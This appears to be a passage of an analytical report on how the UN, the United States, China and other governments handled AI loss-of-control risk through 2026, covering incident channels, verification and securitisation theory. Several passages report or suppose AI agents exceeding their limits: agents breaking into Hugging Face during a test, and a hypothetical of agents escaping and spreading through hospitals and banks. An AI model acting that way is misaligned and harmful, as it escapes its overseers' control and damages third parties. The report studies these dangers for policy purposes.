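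But Guterres was using "existential" as politicians often do, for a danger that deserves the highest priority. He cannot have meant it in the sense that Ord or the US Congress gives it, because few people think inequality could end the human species, though it does enormous harm and could contribute to the collapse of a state. Severe climate change is a closer case, though RAND gave even four degrees of warming a low probability. His list shows that the head of the UN ranks loss of control alongside climate change as a subject for governments, but it includes no estimate of the chance of extinction.

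AI also came up much more often in the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by heads of state and government. It was mentioned in 128 of 194 statements, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation attributes these figures to the UN, along with the view that control, accountability and fair access were the most prominent questions.

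The rise from five to 128 is striking, but the count includes any statement that mentions AI. A president who asks for cheaper access to AI is counted the same way as one who fears human extinction. Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told the Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then. That is a serious warning about human control, but it concerns weapons in a war that people started. To learn how many governments accept the existential argument, someone would have to read all 128 statements and sort them by the danger each one describes.

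Some diplomats make the existential case themselves. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss ambassador and former head of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, co-wrote *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization*, which traces the danger mainly to rivalry between great powers. Diplomats can work on that problem with familiar tools, such as hotlines and regular talks between armed forces, without settling whether a superintelligent machine would seek power. The argument is also narrower than Bengio's, since a laboratory could lose control of its agents even if the great powers were on excellent terms.

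### Decisions and proposals

By the autumn of 2026, the UN's firmest decisions on AI had created forums for studying and discussing it. The Assembly had set up the panel and the dialogue, appointed the panel's members, and passed general resolutions on AI, including one in December 2024 on its military uses. These decisions will probably matter for longer than any single speech, because the panel has to report every year whether or not AI is in the news. None of them requires a company to test a model or a government to stop one.

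The Security Council's September meeting was a briefing, where members make statements but do not vote on a text. It ended with licensing, shared definitions, testing standards, a ban on AI-designed biological weapons and compulsory records of what agents do still only proposals. A binding decision would have needed the consent of the United States, whose representative had just rejected global governance, and of Russia, whose representative wanted each state to make its own rules.

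The proposal with the best prospects was the system for reporting incidents, and the two countries that mattered most, the United States and China, were already discussing one outside the UN. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week that the two countries had talked about notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank that works on preventing wars, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but was still in the car. Britain's plan for common standards has also moved to the G20, where the United States, China and Russia are members and can repeat the objections they raised in New York.

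## How have the United States and China dealt with the risk between them?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither had promised the other to limit what its companies build. The two governments have also given different accounts of some of their meetings, so when one announces a commitment, the other may not have agreed to it.

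### What each government wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", treats AI as a contest that America must win. It criticises rules from international bodies as burdensome and tells officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. It also acknowledges that developers don't understand the inner workings of frontier models well, and calls for research on controlling them, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. That concern does not depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

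Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has made AI a regular subject of talks with Beijing. In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had accepted an alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. These positions are compatible because a warning places little burden on American companies, while a limit on development could make them lose their lead.

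China's government published its own plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In September 2026 its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should have the central role and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. In November a reporter asked the ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

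At home, Beijing has put most of its effort into applying AI across the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Filling its factories and ministries with agents would give China a practical reason to care whether people can stop them, even if it never tries to build superintelligence, but also a reason to oppose rules that would slow their spread.

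### Whether Chinese officials find the danger abstract

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until January 2025, has recalled that Chinese officials found talk of misalignment "a bit abstract". If that is still true, American negotiators would do better to raise the misuse of AI by terrorists and hackers than the risk of AI having the wrong goals.

Chinese official documents complicate this picture, even for Sullivan's time in office. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to take control from people. The revised version of September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The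 framework is only guidance, though, and officials may write about a risk at home without being eager to discuss it with Americans.

Several Chinese specialists openly discussed the risk of losing control of AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the Ministry of State Security, warned in an essay that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the two countries to assess the risks of losing control of AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thought cooperation should focus on a few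 high-risk issues, including loss of control in autonomous systems.

None of them speaks for the government, and a newsletter about AI safety naturally features people who discuss it. In these summaries, they treat loss of control as one of several cross-border hazards and say little about why training might give a system the wrong goals. Sullivan's remark was about misalignment, the cause that Carlsmith and others propose. Chinese officials could well find that theory abstract and still worry about agents that nobody can stop. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, they have had a concrete case to discuss.

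### From Lima to Shenzhen

Both governments have confirmed a human-control understanding, a dialogue and an incident channel. Several other items appear only in American accounts.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Only in American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Talks to start within four to eight weeks, aimed at keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
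| Washington, September 2026 | A further exchange in or by November, and a channel for AI incidents | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new commitment on AI | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Lima understanding between Biden and Xi followed official talks in Geneva that May. It was short, did not define human control, and included no way to check compliance. Sun has suggested extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detail about which uses of AI are acceptable. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on specific red lines. After 2024, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to aisafetychina.

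At the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue, but it did not describe the agenda. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested beforehand that the two countries race to the top on safety and "check brakes before setting off". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused more narrowly on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had made strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic. American and Chinese specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

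Their caution was reasonable, because the talks did not begin within the four to eight weeks Bessent had expected. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade negotiators already meet regularly, which helps to keep AI on the agenda. But tariff specialists may know little about AI safety, and a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks too.

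The clearest joint result came from Xi's state visit to Washington that same week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. Both texts establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese State Council "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

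The American and Chinese accounts differ more on the name of the talks than on the dates. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Since the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, both texts describe the same talks.

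Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one sentence that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and in another that it forbids launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chooses one target on its own would break the first version of the rule but might not break the second.

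The official Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, although it also records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi may have agreed privately to what Bessent described, but until Beijing confirms it, the military pledge is weaker than the 2024 nuclear pledge, which both governments put in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

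Some websites have claimed more than either government has. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement in Shenzhen that does not appear in the Chinese account or in Bessent's interview. Such an agreement would also have been surprising from Trump, who had expressed reluctance about guardrails two months earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

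It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date and the rank of the participants, China's foreign ministry would not give either and referred the reporter to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reports. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But the Chinese account of that meeting mentions no session, Bessent did not describe one afterwards, and no public report of one had appeared by early December. The two sides may have met without announcing it, counted the leaders' own conversation as the dialogue, or missed the date.

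### How an incident channel would work

The two governments have agreed to have a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not shown that it works. Bessent has said that each country should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

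Communication between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered a Chinese bank instead, Chinese investigators would have seen a skilled attack coming from an American company's computers. A message from Washington explaining that a test had gone wrong might have stopped China from retaliating.

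This would be hard. In the real incident, OpenAI took several days to trace the break-in to its own agents, so Washington could not have warned anybody before then, even if the company had told the government as soon as it knew. The channel would work better if the victim could also use it to ask whether an unexplained intrusion came from the other country's systems. American officials could then ask the AI companies to check.

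The governments would also need to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If they wait for deaths or a billion dollars of damage, most warnings will come too late to prevent a confrontation, but officials will soon stop reading the messages if they report every agent that breaks a rule. A workable rule might be to report any unauthorised AI activity that reaches the other country's networks or that the developer fails to stop within a few hours. That would exclude most of what California alleges at OpenAI but include a case like the Australian intrusion if it happened in China.

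A useful message would state which system was involved, what it had done, what access it had gained, whether it was still running and how to shut it out. Such details also make the message more believable. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would truthfully report 90 per cent of accidents but also falsely claim an accident after 60 per cent of attacks, its message should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only to 60 per cent. If the message had to include technical records, which Washington could provide after 90 per cent of accidents but convincingly fake after only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. But those records could also reveal what the model can do and which software flaws it used, and both governments would want to keep that secret.

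The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive, and the following year the two countries set up the hotline, which was at first a teletype link. There was no list of events that required a message, and leaders used the hotline when they saw fit, as they did during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

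In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. Each also promised to do everything it could to make its own weapon harmless, and to give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its territory towards the other country. An AI agreement could copy all three duties by requiring each government to report runaway agents, make the developer shut them down, and give notice before a very large hacking test like the one in July.

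The comparison has limits. The two superpowers owned their nuclear weapons and employed the people who guarded them, while private companies run most frontier AI and may have legal or commercial reasons to stay silent. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, but an AI agent can spend days inside a network before anyone notices. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

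Even a reliable channel would help with only some of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It could keep an AI accident from turning into a war between nuclear powers, and it could warn other countries early about AI agents that were spreading. It would not make a superintelligent system safe, and a warning about a system that nobody can stop might come when little can be done.

### The dispute over naming, signing and checking

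American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which works on the risks of advanced AI, want the two governments to name loss of control as a shared danger. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, supports talks but opposes signed limits on AI, because neither country could verify that the other was complying. Brookings separates risk reduction, which includes warnings and crisis communication, from arms control, which restricts what states may have or do.

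Naming the danger would affect what officials are allowed to discuss. In May, Bessent described talks about non-state actors, which would leave out a model that escapes from a well-run laboratory without anyone stealing it. By November he expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, which is much closer to what the Center for American Progress and IAPS want. But a joint statement that named the danger without defining it could hide a disagreement, so the dialogue on terminology that Xiao proposed may need to come first.

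R Street's objection is strong when a country would gain by cheating. If both governments promised to stop training more powerful models, one could secretly continue and pull ahead, and the other might find out too late. The objection is much weaker for the nuclear understanding of 2024. Neither government can inspect the other's command software, but neither gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. For an incident channel, the objection has intermediate force, because both countries want to avoid a war by mistake but each will be tempted to hide embarrassing incidents.

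The same distinction supports Brookings in separating risk reduction from arms control. The hotline did not limit any missiles, and Washington and Moscow set it up nine years before signing their first treaty limiting nuclear arms. They could check much of that treaty by satellite because missile silos and submarines are large and hard to disguise. AI has nothing as easy to count. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing.

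If training were limited to California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. An inspector who had counted every chip would still not know whether the chips had been used that month to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The inspector would also need records from the machines, and a way to be sure that the operator had not altered the records or moved part of the work elsewhere. A ban on fully automated AI research would be even harder to check, because compliance depends on how a company uses a model it already has.

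Work on verification should continue, even though these difficulties make it unwise to rely on a treaty yet. Without verification, governments that come to believe the danger is real will have no agreement they can trust. Some exchanges could begin without inspectors. Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises in which both countries respond to an imagined AI incident, and Cai wants them to share methods for evaluating models. China would not accept, in Cai's words, "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

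Competition over chips could make later verification harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent has said that China is ordering few of the best American chips still on offer because it is building up its own supply. The restrictions are meant to slow Chinese developers and may do so, but they also push China towards chips whose numbers and locations American officials know much less about. An inspector would need that information to begin work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

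## Why have governments responded so differently?

By the end of 2026 most governments had heard the same warnings about AI, often from the same few scientists and company leaders, but had responded very differently. Governments may have feared a rival more than a shared danger. Poorer states had other needs, and the UN may not have had the right tools. The countries that led in AI had the most to lose from limits on it.

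### How a danger becomes a security issue

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In the standard version of the theory, from the 1990s, a speaker with authority declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that normal politics would rule out, such as acting in secret. The theory does not address whether the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that successful securitisation shows only that the speaker was persuasive.

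It is often hard to tell whether an audience has accepted the claim. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the theory, finds the criteria for acceptance vague and notes that different audiences may disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to convince the British public but won the vote in Parliament. Acceptance is also hard to judge in the case of AI. Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in 2023, which suggests that he had accepted the claim, but the testing institute his government then created could not stop a model's release and was hardly an exceptional measure.

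Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in March 2023, asked why states so often fail to act when all of humanity is threatened. In a thesis abstract reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the outcome depends on the great powers, because no world authority can speak or act for everyone. Leaders can describe a technology as a danger to humanity or as something their nation must have before its rivals do. When the second view prevails, they fear the rival more than the technology. Sears thought that which view prevailed depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

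Sears applied the theory to atomic energy, biological weapons and AI. The great powers did agree to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing the treaty. He died two months before the extinction statement and eight months before the Bletchley summit, so his work on AI predates most of what governments have done about it.

### The atomic plan of 1946

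In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under certain conditions. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan, under which an international authority would control the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN in June, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards, while keeping the veto.

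Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet plan required it to give them up before anyone could check whether Moscow was building its own. Washington was also bringing its soldiers home and thought it needed the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan from taking effect.

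Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show how little official language can reveal about a government's intentions. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving out international control. But in August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

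The case fits Sears's theory, since both governments feared each other more than the bomb. But it cannot show that this fear was decisive. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two sides also had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against applying the lessons too directly to AI, where private companies lead and monitoring is harder. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and AI has no comparable example.

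*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on how the world came to depend on nuclear weapons, puts more weight on timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that in the 1940s people did not yet agree that the bomb threatened humanity, and President Truman was only half persuaded. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had built their defences around the bomb.

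Leaders can also leave such a danger to their successors. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 2 per cent over a four-year presidential term but about 39 per cent over a century. The author thinks the risk from AI could accumulate in the same way if keeping it aligned turns out to be a task that never ends.

### Who speaks for humanity about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts on AI and found both of Sears's versions in them. The extinction statement describes a threat to humanity. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times. About 11 per cent of the report's coded passages concern military uses and about 3 per cent concern regulation, compared with under 2 per cent and about 20 per cent in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Two official bodies in the same country can therefore describe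 AI as a contest to win or a risk to manage.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic than Sears about national security. A state that requires its companies to stop their AI models from helping with biological weapons also protects other countries, even if it acts only in its own interest. Guarding powerful models against Chinese spies also keeps them from terrorists. A focus on national security becomes a problem when defeating the rival becomes the main aim. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

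Other scholars distrust the appeal to humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to Sears that someone has to decide what humanity is and how to protect it. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Bareis and colleagues argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shifting power and locking in policies. They would prefer governments to look at how AI is built into society now, including who owns the infrastructure.

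These warnings about emergency powers are reasonable, but there is limited evidence that they describe AI policy so far. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers for their review in September 2024, before most of the policies and all of the incidents of 2026. The closest thing to an exceptional measure since then is Washington's unpublished system for approving models, and fear of hacking is enough to explain most of that system without fear of human extinction.

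### Access, capacity and inequality

Many developing countries have told the UN that they are more worried about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. CADE reports that in the Security Council debate of September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" and said Africa had little data infrastructure. Algeria made a similar point about internet coverage. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa and asked for global frameworks to make AI governance fair.

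Governments elsewhere stressed other things. Panama wanted a global framework for transparency and accountability. Pakistan's defence minister said autonomous munitions had been used in recent clashes in his region, and argued that AI makes it easier to resort to force. South Korea, a wealthy country with its own AI industry, compared the moment to the UN's founding. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* quotes South Korean president Lee Jae Myung recalling that the UN's central concern eighty years earlier had been the threat of nuclear weapons.

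The Group of 77, a UN negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries, has mostly focused on access to AI. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, its leaders rejected technological monopolies and called for more technology transfer. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on building AI capacity in developing countries. But members leave their disagreements out of joint texts. The group includes Singapore, which has argued that countries without frontier developers still need to care how others build AI, and Paraguay, which joined the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel.

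A government may put access to AI first without rejecting the existential argument. It can improve its own schools and electricity supply, but it has very little influence over how a laboratory in California tests its agents. It may also suspect that limits on AI would preserve other countries' lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any, and a freeze on frontier AI could look similar to governments in Nairobi or Lima.

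The evidence that these priorities changed in 2026 is weak. The declaration from the AI summit India hosted that February did not mention loss of control. Liberia's call for early action, made at the Security Council in September, was more urgent than most African statements a year earlier, but it concerned cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

### Institutions built for other dangers

The Security Council was designed to deal with states and armed groups whose actions it can identify. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in 2026 under the heading "Aware but Unwired", finds five gaps in how it handles AI:

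- It has no regular access to technical experts on the risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter.
- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

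Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose binding measures such as sanctions. Suppose a company's AI agents escape during a test and spread through hospitals and banks in twelve countries. No state has attacked another, and the company intended no harm.

The UN Security Council could still call this a threat to the peace, because that category does not require an aggressor. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as such a threat, and in 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Deciding what to order and whom to address would be harder. The order would most obviously go to the company's home government, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so that government would probably have a veto.

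The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN Security Council mostly lacks political will, not mechanisms for acting. It recommends regular briefings and a clearer reading of Article 39 rather than a new body, which would need an agreement that the permanent members do not have. Some members do not want the Council to take up AI at all. In December 2024, according to Digital Watch, Russia opposed discussing it there as a separate topic.

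National institutions also influence what governments think they are regulating. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", and the terms linking the other words concerned certification, as they would for a medical device. In American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability". In Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability". Officials from all three could therefore agree to promote "AI safety" and then pursue different policies.

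Guo and Zhang conclude that rivalry alone cannot explain the differences. Their word counts support that conclusion but do not show that institutions caused the differences, because each government may have chosen institutions that suited its aims.

### What the leaders stand to lose

The United States would lose far more than Somalia would from a limit on frontier AI. This may be the simplest reason why the US government rejects global governance while China, which is behind the United States in AI, wants the UN to have the central role. The EU, with few frontier developers of its own, has adopted the strictest binding rules.

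But a leading state may also want limits that preserve its lead. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the 1946 plan as a way to maintain the American atomic monopoly. States with advanced military AI have also taken different positions. The Geneva Graduate Institute reports that the United States, Britain and France backed international work on responsible military AI, while China declined to endorse a 2024 plan for action and Russia stayed away from the summit process. A government's position therefore depends on who would write the rules and whether anyone could enforce them, as well as on who is ahead.

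### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | What should change a government's response | Case that fits | Case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Better or worse relations between great powers | The failure of 1946 | The US-China incident channel, agreed during a dispute over chips |
| Other priorities | More access to AI, or direct harm from it | Somalia and Algeria in 2025 | Liberia's call for early action in 2026 |
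| Institutional fit | New offices or legal powers | Loss of control in the EU's rules for AI products | Washington's change of practice in 2026, before any new law |
| Interest | A change in who leads | American opposition to global governance | American approval of models at home |

The best way to seek an agreement depends on which explanation is right. If Somalia gained plenty of data centres, its government might give more attention to the risk of losing control of AI, as the priorities explanation predicts, or become less willing to accept limits, as the interest explanation predicts. Friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing should help a great deal if Sears is right, but much less if the United States mainly wants to protect its lead. A new UN agency would help if the problem is a lack of suitable institutions, but the strongest states would keep it weak if the problem is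 interest.

Britain is hard to explain with any of the four. It went from recommending resilience in 2025 to seeking global safety standards in 2026, although its industry, seat on the Council and rivalries had hardly changed. Paraguay's vote is also puzzling, because it has no frontier AI to protect and the panel it opposed could only give advice. It may simply have wanted to support Washington.

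Governments may also respond to evidence, a possibility that none of the four explanations emphasizes. The United States had tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, but it became much stricter after Anthropic announced Mythos. Britain changed its position after the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the United States still opposed global governance after both events.
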